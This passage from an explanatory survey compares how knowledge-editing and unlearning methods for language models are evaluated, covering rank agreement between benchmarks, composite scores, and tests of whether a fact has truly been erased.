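Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all such vectors so far, and the editor updates both with every batch. Performance collapsed immediately without this step. When the step was included, Ma and colleagues found that edits in the second half of a sequence worked better if the editor had already made the edits in the first half.

Their explanation is that more edits give better estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$, which keep the weight changes small and nearly perpendicular to one another, so the changes interfere less. Their own editor, StableEdit, therefore starts with practice edits. It also removes correlations between the components. The mathematical argument assumes that edits come at random from one fixed distribution and that the statistics stabilize over time. A real stream of corrections might be about politics one month and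 medicine the next, which would fit those assumptions less well.

Batch size may also matter. Ma and colleagues applied about 20,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. When Liu and colleagues applied a similar number of CounterFact edits one at a time, UltraEdit and RLEdit ended with efficacy scores of 60% and 65% on the two-way comparison, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, explain the damage differently. A weight matrix stretches its input strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. They found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the strong directions, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Their method, REVIVE, can be added to existing editors to protect those directions, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits. This explanation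 may be compatible with the one based on growing weights, since large updates could disturb the strong directions.

Other editors limit which parameters can change. *EngramEdit* (2026) works on models that have a separate memory of embeddings for short sequences of tokens. It edits only selected embeddings in that memory and penalises large changes to the ones that many texts share. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its original average score on six general tasks. The decline was larger on MRPC, where norm-anchor scaling also lost the most. *HiEdit* (2026) reports scores close to the original model's on most tasks after 10,000 edits, whereas scores for the other editors it tested dropped sharply after 5,000.

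The content of the edits matters as well as their number. *ManiEdit* (2026) tests edits made of free text instead of a subject, relation and object. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scores on SST-2, CoLA and MRPC fell to near zero after only 100 such edits with AnyEdit or RECT, and by 500 with MOSE. With ManiEdit, scores stayed within about two points of the original after 500 edits. Other papers make 20,000 edits, but each free-text edit may require the model to store much more than one new city for the Eiffel Tower.

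## Whether the metrics rank editing methods alike

A test that inflates every score can still help someone choose an editing method if it ranks the methods correctly. But different tests often rank them differently, for several possible reasons. The tests may measure different properties or use different ways to determine the model's answer. Scores may be so close to the maximum that the ranking depends on tiny differences. The data may be faulty, or one test may make a single edit while another makes thousands.

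### Kendall's tau

**Kendall's tau** measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of editors and checks whether both tests prefer the same one. If $n$ editors give $A$ pairs that agree and $D$ pairs that disagree, then

$$\tau = \frac{A - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they order half the pairs the same way. Suppose one test ranks ROME first, MEMIT second and MEND third, and another swaps the last two. The rankings order two of the three pairs the same way and one pair differently, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

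The next table applies this to efficacy on QAEdit with Llama 2. The usual test supplies the answer tokens, and WILD uses free generation. The tau values are new calculations from the scores Yang and colleagues published.

| Editor | Usual test | Rank | WILD | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1 | 0.611 | 1 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 2 | 0.216 | 5 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 3 | 0.012 | 6 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 4 | 0.585 | 2 |
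| MEND | 0.942 | 5 | 0.333 | 4 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 6 | 0.552 | 3 |

FT-M ranks first in both tests, so the tests agree on all five pairs that include it. Both also rank WISE above GRACE, and ROME above MEND and MEMIT, bringing the total to eight agreements. WISE and GRACE rank above ROME, MEND and MEMIT in the usual test but below all three under WILD, so the tests disagree on those six pairs. MEND and MEMIT also swap places, bringing the total to seven disagreements. Tau is therefore (8 − 7)/15, or 0.07.

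On Mistral, the tests order five pairs of editors the same way and ten pairs differently, so tau is −0.33. On Llama 3, where there are only five editors, the tests order five pairs the same way and five differently, so tau is 0. Two random rankings of six editors would give a tau of −0.33 or lower about 23% of the time, so the Mistral result doesn't show that the tests tend to rank editors in opposite orders.

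But as the last two columns of this table show, each test ranks the editors fairly consistently when the dataset changes from QAEdit to zsRE, so chance alone does not explain the lack of agreement.

| Model | Usual test against WILD, on QAEdit | QAEdit against zsRE, usual test | QAEdit against zsRE, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | −0.33 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

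The ranking of the editing methods therefore depends more on the test than on which of these two datasets the questions come from. The exception is WILD on Mistral, where four of the six methods scored within two points of one another on QAEdit, so small differences could easily change their order.

### Which change of test reorders the editors

WILD differs from the usual test in four ways, so these values don't isolate the effect of free generation. Yang and colleagues' step-by-step results for Llama 3 make it possible to calculate tau for one change at a time, starting from the bare question.

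| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| The model generates the answer tokens instead of receiving them | 1.00 |
| An LLM judge marks the answer instead of counting matching tokens | 1.00 |
| The prompt includes an instruction | 0.40 |
| The output continues to a natural stopping point | 0.00 |

Removing the supplied tokens did not change the order of the five editors. Letting the output continue moved FT-M from first to fourth. Adding the instruction moved GRACE from second to last and left the other four in the same order.

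These effects depend on one another. Once the prompt includes the instruction, letting the output continue changes the order of only one pair, FT-M and MEMIT, whose WILD scores are 0.528 and 0.529. A study that used free generation could therefore still get much the same ranking as the usual test if it cut the output at the target's length and used the exact prompt from the edit.

### Likelihood comparisons, top answers and generated text

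Pohl and colleagues scored the same edits in up to three ways. They tested MEMIT, LoRA and two editors that put edited facts in the prompt, one including all of them and the other only the four closest to the question. The table gives their results for CounterFact on GPT-J, with 16 edits at a time.

| Editor | New answer more likely than old | Share of answer tokens ranked first | Answer found in generated text |
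|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.866 | 0.312 | 0.462 |
| Four closest edits in the prompt | 0.800 | 0.365 | 0.505 |
| All edits in the prompt | 0.794 | 0.391 | 0.511 |
| LoRA | 0.688 | 0.356 | 0.442 |
| None | 0.614 | 0.095 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors by the likelihood comparison and last by top-token accuracy. Pohl and colleagues write that it also does worst by free generation, but it ranks third in their table, slightly ahead of LoRA. MEMIT has the same three ranks on GPT-2 XL.

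Pohl and colleagues also say that most of the orderings agree, and their results support this for two of the three scores. Across four datasets and two models, top-token accuracy and free generation rank 38 of 48 pairs of editors the same way. The likelihood comparison, which they could use only on CounterFact, agrees with the other two scores on 12 of 24 pairs. Top-token accuracy can therefore serve as a rough guide to how these editors rank on generated text, but the likelihood comparison is not reliable for this.

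On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J scores 0.543 by free generation, higher than any of the four editors, the best of which is LoRA at 0.537. By top-token accuracy, the unedited model comes last at 0.353. Pohl and colleagues point out that RippleEdits deliberately includes questions the unedited model already answers correctly, to test whether an edit causes the model to forget. The unedited model therefore gets full credit for those questions. The benchmark's creators chose them by checking generated text, so this advantage may not fully carry over to top-token accuracy.

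An overall RippleEdits score therefore combines credit for making the right changes with credit for changing nothing, so the unedited model is an essential baseline. Without it, LoRA would seem to be a good editor on this benchmark.

### One edit or two thousand

Changing the number of edits can reverse a ranking even if the questions and scoring stay the same. Pohl and colleagues repeated their tests with 1 to 2,048 edits made together. The table gives GPT-J's free-generation accuracy for the smallest and largest batches.

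| Editor | RippleEdits, 1 edit | RippleEdits, 2,048 edits | MQuAKE, 1 edit | MQuAKE, 2,048 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits in the prompt | 0.729 | 0.390 | 0.377 | 0.069 |
| Four closest edits in the prompt | 0.729 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.107 |
| LoRA | 0.575 | 0.018 | 0.153 | 0.222 |
| MEMIT | 0.463 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.117 |
| None | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

On RippleEdits, MEMIT moves from last of the four editors to first because the others' scores fall below its own, which hardly changes. The unedited model scores higher than all of them. On MQuAKE, the two rankings are nearly opposite (tau = −0.67).

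The causes differ between editors. The editor that puts every edit in the prompt has to drop some once the batch is too large. Retrieval avoids this, but the relevant facts become harder to find as the store grows. LoRA's results partly reflect its settings, which Pohl and colleagues tuned for batches of 16.

LoRA ranked first on MQuAKE with 2,048 edits, but it also made GPT-J much worse at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 47.4% after LoRA edits, but only to 66.8% after MEMIT edits. Someone who needs to make thousands of edits might reasonably prefer MEMIT, even though LoRA's MQuAKE score is almost twice as high.

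### Ten editors on two datasets

If a measure captures a stable quality of an editor, it should rank editors similarly on different datasets. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* tests this with ten editors on Llama 3. Each editor makes 2,000 edits at once from CounterFact and, separately, 2,000 from zsRE. The table gives tau between the rankings on the two datasets. The paper's tau values match its scores only if the unedited model is counted as an eleventh editor, so the last column gives tau recalculated without that model, with the standard adjustment for ties.

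| Measure | Tau as published | Tau for the ten editors alone |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase generalization | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Specificity: exact match with the reference answer | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Specificity: usual score for each dataset | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Specificity: KL divergence from the original model | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Specificity: top-1 overlap with the original model | 0.97 | 0.97 |

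Editing methods rank in almost the same order from one benchmark to another on efficacy, but their order on the usual specificity scores hardly carries over. A method's rank on CounterFact's specificity test therefore barely predicts its rank on zsRE's.

The row for the usual score is the weakest evidence because that score is a likelihood comparison on CounterFact but top-token accuracy on zsRE. Exact matching is the same measure on both datasets, so its low tau is stronger evidence.

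The values are low partly because many of the editors have nearly identical scores. On CounterFact, the usual specificity scores of MEMIT, RECT and two related editors lie between 87.7 and 87.9, so a difference of 0.1 points can change their order.

The faulty reference answers in zsRE add to the problem, because an edit can raise the score just by teaching the model the format of those answers. PMET has the second-highest usual score on zsRE, at 47.8 compared with 38.6 for the unedited model, but editing left the most probable next token unchanged on only 13.1% of questions.

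WISE's rank depends most on the choice of measure. On CounterFact, it ranks ninth of ten on both older specificity scores and first on every measure of drift from the original model. WISE left the most probable next token unchanged on 97.7% of questions, compared with 76.8% for MEMIT. But its efficacy was only 18.0%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model and 97.4% for MEMIT, so it preserved the model's answers largely by making few of the requested changes.

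Even the newer measures disagree about WISE on zsRE, where it ranks first by top-1 overlap and seventh by KL divergence. WISE may often keep the same most likely token while greatly changing the probabilities of the others. A high tau also doesn't prove that a measure captures the right thing, because a score based on something irrelevant, such as the length of an editor's name, would rank the ten editors identically on both datasets.

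### Scores near 100%

Efficacy scores can also be too close together for their order to mean much. On CounterFact with Llama 2, the six editors that Yang and colleagues tested score between 0.996 and 1.000 under the usual test. Under WILD, their scores range from 0.013 to 0.867. GRACE is third under the usual test, at 0.998, and last under WILD.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found editing methods scoring close together near 100% on three other datasets in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* With Llama 2, LoRA and FT-M scored 100% or just below on all three, and ROME and MEMIT scored between 94% and 98%. The unedited model already scored between 37% and 61%.

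HalluEditBench uses questions that each model answered incorrectly before editing. Every model therefore starts with an efficacy of 0%, and editors get no credit for what it already knew. The benchmark draws on Wikidata and has over 6,000 of these errors from three models, covering nine domains such as health, geography and business.

FT-M, which had been at the top of the older tests, scored only about 60% on Llama 2 and Mistral. The usual order on HalluEditBench, from best to worst, was:

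1. GRACE
2. ICE, which puts the new fact in the prompt
3. LoRA
4. ROME
5. MEMIT
6. FT-M
7. FT-L, a form of fine-tuning that limits how far the weights can move

Huang and colleagues argue that the older datasets are unreliable because nobody had checked that the models got the answers wrong before editing. This is a real fault, but it can't explain why FT-M's score fell, because a score of 100% after editing means FT-M also succeeded on the facts the model had got wrong. The new questions may be harder, or the scoring may be stricter, since many older tests supply the answer tokens.

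The ranking of methods can also depend on the kind of edit. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) reports that in short tests with Llama 2, MEND succeeded on 49% of CounterFact edits and MEMIT on 98%. On true facts from zsRE, MEND scored 94% and MEMIT 92%. Before editing, the model already treated 58% of those zsRE facts as true, compared with 2% of the CounterFact edits. It may be much easier for a method that makes small changes to strengthen an answer than to replace one.

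### Five properties, no overall winner

HalluEditBench measures five properties of each edit. One of its examples updates OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki.

| Property | Test | How to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI? | Give the new answer |
| Generalization | Rewordings, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Answer in line with the new fact |
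| Portability | Questions with two to six steps, such as where the chief scientist was born | Use the new fact in the chain |
| Locality | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | Give the same answer as before |
| Robustness | Up to ten follow-up turns that challenge the answer | Keep supporting the new fact |

No editor came first on every property. GRACE led on efficacy but did worse than the unedited model on every kind of generalization question. ICE was the only editor that clearly improved generalization. It improved portability slightly at most, while the others mostly scored below the unedited model on that property. FT-M ranked near the bottom on efficacy but had the best locality on both Llama 2 and Mistral.

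Huang and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between efficacy and locality. Their published rankings give a rank correlation (tau) of −0.24 between the two metrics on Llama 2 and 0.24 on Mistral. Locality rankings also differ between the two models (tau = 0.14). For example, GRACE ranks last of seven methods for locality on Llama 2 but third on Mistral.

A low tau between a locality test and an efficacy test doesn't mean that either is wrong, because they measure different properties. But two efficacy tests should rank editing methods similarly, so a low tau between them needs an explanation.

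GRACE ranks first for efficacy on HalluEditBench and last under WILD on Llama 2, although both tests use questions that the model originally got wrong. WILD puts an instruction before the question, while HalluEditBench asks the question that exposed the error, so GRACE may recognise only HalluEditBench's prompt.

GRACE's specificity varies just as much. It scored a perfect 1.000 in Yang and colleagues' tests with 1,000 edits, which used unrelated questions from zsRE. It had the lowest locality on Llama 2 in HalluEditBench, which uses questions about other facts about the edited subject. A question about OpenAI's chief executive is much closer to the edited prompt than a question about a film, so it is more likely to activate the stored edit.

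The robustness test ranks the editors differently again. ICE and GRACE, the two most effective editors, had scores that were among the quickest to fall when the edited models were challenged. ROME and MEMIT kept almost the same scores through ten turns on Llama 3 and Mistral, but every editor's score fell sharply on Llama 2. The score is the share of "yes" answers in each round, so a model that agrees with everything would look very robust. The test would be stronger if some of the correct answers were "no".

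### Editing success in a whole article

An edited model's short answers may also be a poor guide to its longer text. In LEME, Rosati and colleagues' protocol, the edited model writes two passages. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one passage is about the tower and the other is about the Champ de Mars, the park in Paris where it stands. The prompts list details to include, such as the city, the country and the tower's architect.

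Raters score the passages from 1 to 7 on nine statements, which cover five qualities:

- *Edit consistency*: the passage about the tower treats the new location as true, and the one about the park doesn't contradict it.
- *Factual consistency*: most of the old facts, apart from the edited one, are still correct.
- *Internal consistency*: the passages don't contradict themselves or each other.
- *Topicality*: each passage stays on its subject.
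- *Naturalness*: the text sounds like something a person would write.

Student volunteers rated 72 passages. Rosati and colleagues then trained a small language model on those ratings and a larger set from GPT-4, and used it to rate the passages in the main comparison. The table shows the model's ratings alongside short-answer scores for CounterFact edits on the chat version of Llama 2. The ratings are for the passage about the edited subject, except for naturalness, which covers both passages.

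| Editor | Short: edit success (%) | Short: locality (%) | Long: edit consistency | Long: factual consistency | Long: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98 | 96 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| ROME | 97 | 94 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MEND | 49 | 92 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 31 | 73 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| IKE | 22 | 52 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| None | – | – | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 |

Fine-tuning ranks fourth of five editors by short-answer success but first by edit consistency. The two metrics order five pairs of editors the same way and five the opposite way, so Kendall's tau is 0. Fine-tuning also produces by far the least natural text, which makes its first place less impressive. One passage by a fine-tuned model calls the politician Tony Benn a "Bostonian" and gives his parents as "Boston and Boston". Text like this can score well on edit consistency because it repeats the new answer everywhere.

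MEMIT has the best locality in the short test, but its factual consistency is only 1.6, compared with 4.0 for the unedited model. The short test measures locality on other subjects, while factual consistency is rated on a passage about the edited subject, where MEMIT is most likely to damage other facts. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that some old facts ought to change after an edit, so a low rating reflects both proper consequences of the edit and real damage.

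Rosati and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between the short and long measures, and none was above 0.17. The correlation between short-answer success and edit consistency was only 0.10, even though both test whether the edit worked. The researchers suggest that short tests measure little more than which words tend to occur together.

Unreliable ratings could explain part of this result. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the human raters scored 0.34 overall, 0.55 for edit consistency and −0.02 for internal consistency, so they had no shared idea of what internal consistency meant. Such noise lowers correlations, so the true correlation between short and long tests is probably stronger than 0.17. The LEME results are therefore better evidence about edit consistency, factual consistency and naturalness than about contradictions within the text.

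### When one average hides a reversal

Many papers combine several properties into one composite score, which makes it easy to pick a best method. The table shows how this affects the comparison between FT-M and GRACE after 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits to Llama 2. The efficacy and specificity scores come from Yang and colleagues, and the two kinds of mean are calculated from them.

| Test | Editor | Efficacy | Specificity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
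|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | FT-M | 0.973 | 0.420 | 0.697 | 0.587 |
| Usual | GRACE | 0.370 | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.540 |
| WILD | FT-M | 0.531 | 0.072 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| WILD | GRACE | 0.015 | 1.000 | 0.508 | 0.030 |

Under the usual test, FT-M and GRACE have almost equal arithmetic means despite their opposite strengths. FT-M leads by 60 points on efficacy, and GRACE leads by 58 on specificity. Under WILD, GRACE's mean is much higher than FT-M's, even though only 1.5% of GRACE's edits succeeded.

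The harmonic mean of two scores $a$ and $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either score is low. Under WILD, it reverses the order and puts FT-M first. It is a better composite than the ordinary mean because it gives an editor that does nothing a score of zero rather than 0.5. But FT-M's narrow lead is little reason to recommend the method, since its edits destroyed almost all the unrelated knowledge in the test.

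A combined score also depends on which specificity measure it includes. In the comparison of ten editors, PMET scores higher than MEMIT on CounterFact's combined score with the usual specificity measure (91.4 to 87.9), but lower when top-1 overlap replaces that measure (80.5 to 83.9). PMET does better on reworded prompts and MEMIT changes less of the model's other output, so the choice between them depends on which matters more for the job.

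## Testing that a fact has been erased

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome succeeds if the model answers "Rome". An erasure succeeds only if the model can no longer supply "Paris", whatever it answers instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, write the two goals as conditions on the changed model $f$, for a question $x$ whose original answer is $y$:

$$\text{editing: } f(x) = y^* \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } f(x) \neq y.$$

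Editing specifies the answer $y^*$ that the model should give. Unlearning only rules out one answer, so by this definition a model that answers "Rome" instead of "Paris" has unlearned the fact. If the fact were somebody's home address, a false answer could send people to a stranger's door, and the true address might still come up when someone words the question differently.

### Four meanings of erasure

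"Erased" can mean at least four things, and testing each of them requires different access to the model.

| Meaning | Result for the Eiffel Tower | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer gives the answer | No wording of the question produces "Paris" | Outputs |
| The model no longer ranks the answer highly | "Paris" is not among the most probable answers | Probabilities, or many sampled outputs |
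| The model no longer carries the answer internally | Nothing in the weights or internal states links the tower to Paris | Weights |
| The model behaves as if it had never seen the fact | Its answers match those of a model trained without the tower | A retrained reference model |

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. If it has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about the tower, it no longer gives the answer, but the information may still be in its weights. A model that was never trained on text about the tower might still answer "Paris" because it learned that Gustave Eiffel was French. Forcing the probability of "Paris" to zero would make the edited model less like that reference model, and the unusually low probability could reveal that a fact had been removed.

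The reference model is the hardest of these to obtain, since training a large model again without one fact takes about as much computation as training it the first time. Researchers therefore work mostly with invented facts that they add by fine-tuning. The best-known dataset, TOFU, has 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the authors and then try to erase a few of them from it. A second copy, fine-tuned on all the authors except those few, serves as the reference.

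### Editors that teach a refusal

Li and colleagues turned five editors into unlearning methods by making a refusal such as "I don't know" the new answer, then compared them with four established unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the original answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same while also training the model on facts it should keep, and KL is similar to gradient difference. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal.

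The table gives results for Llama 2 after an attempt to make it forget 40 real-world facts from TOFU. Each number is the share of the original answer's words that appear in the model's output. Before any change, this share was 0.82.

| Method | Facts to forget | The same facts, reworded | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
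| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient ascent, ROME and MEMIT stopped the model from producing the facts, but they did so by ruining the model. AlphaEdit did best overall. GRACE preserved the model's other knowledge, but the model still produced nearly all the facts GRACE was supposed to suppress when the questions were reworded. This is consistent with GRACE responding only to prompts very close to the edited one.

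Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit beat all the unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining. Their score adds the share forgotten to the share kept, so 2 is perfect, and a ruined or unchanged model gets about 1. The claim holds on Llama 2, where AlphaEdit scored 1.61, WISE 1.48 and gradient difference 1.32, but not on Mistral, where the table's figures give 1.52 for gradient difference, 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.08 for WISE. Gradient difference has the advantage of training on facts to keep, which the editing methods do not use. The editing methods also did worse on facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. On 20 questions about invented contracts, DPO scored 1.68 with Llama 2, while WISE scored 1.26 and AlphaEdit 1.20.

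Li and colleagues also improved the results of ROME and MEMIT by joining five questions into a single edit, which was possible because many questions can share one refusal. This cut 80 edits to 16. ROME then scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit.

These results cover the text the models generate. The paper also reports the probability of the original answers, but the values are hard to interpret. The probability is 0.82 after MEMIT, whose output shares almost no words with the original answers, and 0.35 after GRACE, which still gives most of them. A plain probability of the answer should be higher for GRACE, so these values are little evidence of whether the old answers still rank highly. The comparison also included no tests of the models' internals. WISE, for example, leaves the original weights unchanged, so it can't have erased anything from them.

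### The old answer among twenty candidates

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) use a stricter definition. A deletion fails if the old answer $y_i$ appears anywhere in a set $C_i$ of $B$ candidates drawn from the edited model. Over $N$ facts, the failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y_i \in C_i\right].$$

Some erasure tests allow several candidate answers because one correct answer in a short list can be enough to do harm. If a model gives ten phone numbers and one is right, a stranger can try all ten, so the person who asked for the deletion would be unlikely to consider the number deleted.

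They edited GPT-J one fact at a time, using 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE that the model knew and could answer in a single token. Some candidate answers came from the model's responses to reworded questions, which anyone with access to its outputs can collect. Others came from the logit lens, a research tool that converts the model's internal state at an intermediate layer into probabilities over its vocabulary. The table shows how often the "deleted" answer was among 20 candidates on CounterFact, alongside the usual measure of success, the rewrite score or its erasure version.

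| Goal of the edit | ROME: rewrite score | ROME: found in internal states | ROME: found by rewording | MEMIT: rewrite score | MEMIT: found in internal states | MEMIT: found by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the old answer improbable | 99.7 | 22.2 | 22.8 | 98.7 | 39.2 | 34.1 |
| Make the model answer "dummy" | 99.6 | 36.8 | 29.0 | 87.5 | 67.1 | 49.3 |
| Make a false answer probable | 99.3 | 99.2 | 20.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 36.4 |
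| Flatten the probabilities at intermediate layers | 99.7 | 1.7 | 27.9 | 96.4 | 34.2 | 50.8 |

All the ROME edits have rewrite scores above 99, but the share of old answers found in the internal states ranges from under 2% to over 99%. The rewrite score therefore does not indicate whether an answer is gone by this standard. A second way of reading the internal states gave slightly higher figures, including 38% for ROME's "dummy" edits. Even a single candidate answer was correct 18% of the time. On zsRE, the worst result for "dummy" edits was 89%, with MEMIT.

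The third row is the ordinary kind of edit, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. After these edits, the old answer was still readable inside the model in almost every case on CounterFact, possibly because pushing a model towards one city also makes other cities, including the old answer, more likely at intermediate layers. For ROME on zsRE, however, the old answer was readable in only 21% of cases, a lower rate than for any other goal in the table except flattening.

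Patil and colleagues designed the edits in the last row to defeat the internal test. With ROME these edits nearly succeeded, but rewording the question still brought up the old answer 28% of the time. Adding reworded questions to the edit did not help unless the tester used the same rewordings. Much more forceful edits lowered the rate, but changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 28 percentage points instead of about 6.

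A list of 20 candidates can also contain the right answer by luck. If the question is about somebody's mother tongue, 20 plausible languages will often include the right one, even if the model never learned anything about that person. The main results don't include a model that never learned the facts, so part of each figure may be due to luck. Luck cannot easily explain the differences between rows, though, since every row uses the same facts and the same number of candidates.

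### Vectors that encode a concept

An answer that appears in the internal states must come from somewhere in the weights. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, look for it there directly. The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i c_i(x)\,v_i,$$

where the vectors $v_i$ are part of the model's weights and the coefficients $c_i(x)$ depend on the input. Each vector makes some tokens more likely, and listing those tokens often shows what it encodes. A vector for the Eiffel Tower might favour "Paris", "tower" and "iron", for example.

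Hong and colleagues call such vectors concept vectors. They kept only those that strongly affect text about their own concept and hardly affect text about other concepts. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers hundreds of concepts in two open models, LLaMA and OLMo. It checks both the model's answers and how far unlearning has changed the vectors.

The unlearning methods that Hong and colleagues tested barely changed the concept vectors $v_i$. They mostly stopped the model from using the vectors, by lowering the coefficients $c_i(x)$. Any input that raises a coefficient makes the knowledge available again. When Hong and colleagues damaged the vectors directly, the models lost the associated knowledge and became harder to trick into revealing it. This is good evidence that the vectors left behind by unlearning matter.

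The test is better at detecting failure than confirming success. A concept's vectors are only some of the weights that encode it, so Hong and colleagues treat erasing them as necessary but not sufficient for full erasure. The test also applies to whole concepts rather than single facts. Someone who wants a model to forget one fact about the Eiffel Tower but still know what the tower is shouldn't want the tower's vectors destroyed.

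### Which forgetting metrics hold up

The many measures of forgetting can be tested on models whose knowledge is known in advance. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 metrics this way, using TOFU and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar material without them. A metric's *faithfulness* is the chance that it gives a higher knowledge score to a random model from the first group than to a random model from the second. Assigning scores at random would give a faithfulness of 0.5.

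They also tested each metric's *robustness* on about 400 models that had been through unlearning, leaving out those that had lost too much general ability or still failed that metric. A good metric's result should hold after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely and adds no knowledge. When a model is briefly retrained on the forgotten facts, its score on the metric should also rise no faster than that of a model never trained on them. The metric's overall score is the harmonic mean of its faithfulness and robustness.

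The last column comes from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), which repeated the exercise with 150 unlearned models and a different robustness formula.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | How little of the answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
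| Exact Memorization | Share of answer tokens ranked first, with earlier tokens supplied | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth Ratio | Likelihood of wrong answers relative to a reworded correct one | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded correct answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap between the output and the answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
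| Membership inference (loss) | Whether the model's error on a text shows that it trained on that text | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Extraction Strength ranked first in 2025 and was still the best metric based only on outputs in 2026. Truth Ratio separates the two groups of models best but is unreliable once someone alters the model. Membership inference was similarly unreliable in the 2025 results, mostly because quantizing the model could reverse the result.

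Exact Memorization is essentially the top-token accuracy that editing papers use with teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens at each step. Supplying these tokens inflates editing scores but makes an erasure test stricter, because it reveals knowledge that would not appear in the model's own text.

The two robustness formulas differ in what they penalise. If a knowledge score is $m$ before quantization and $m'$ after it, they are

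$$\text{2025: } \min\left(\frac{m}{m'}, 1\right) \qquad\qquad \text{2026: } 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}.$$

Suppose the score falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after quantization. The older formula gives a perfect 1 because no knowledge has returned. The newer one gives 0.67 because it also penalizes drops, on the assumption that quantization shouldn't remove knowledge either. Lee and colleagues note that some scores, such as ROUGE, can fall because quantization makes a model write worse text, regardless of what the model knows.

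### Measuring how deep the erasure goes

Lee and colleagues also propose a metric of their own, which compares three models: the original, the unlearned one and a reference that never saw the facts. They replace the original's internal state at one layer with the reference's state and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Then they repeat this with the unlearned model's state. If $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$ are the two falls at layer $\ell$, the Unlearning Depth Score for one fact is

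$$\frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}} \times \operatorname{clip}\left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ref}}},$$

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums leave out layers where the reference makes almost no difference. In an invented example with two layers, the reference lowers the log-probability by 2 and 1, and the unlearned model by 0.5 and 1. The score is then (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5, so half of the fact has gone.

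The depth score had the highest faithfulness of 20 metrics (0.97) and the highest overall score (0.95). A version of the logit lens came second, with 0.90. The depth score's own creators produced this ranking, using one dataset and one small model. In one example from their paper, where the answer was "historical fiction", the logit lens rated the fact 80% erased and the depth score only 21%. The two tests can disagree because the logit lens translates internal states in a fixed way, so it fails if unlearning has only changed how the model represents the fact. In the depth test, the original model's later layers process the state and may still be able to decode it. The same problem could affect Patil and colleagues' best result, since an answer that the logit lens no longer finds may still be present in the model.

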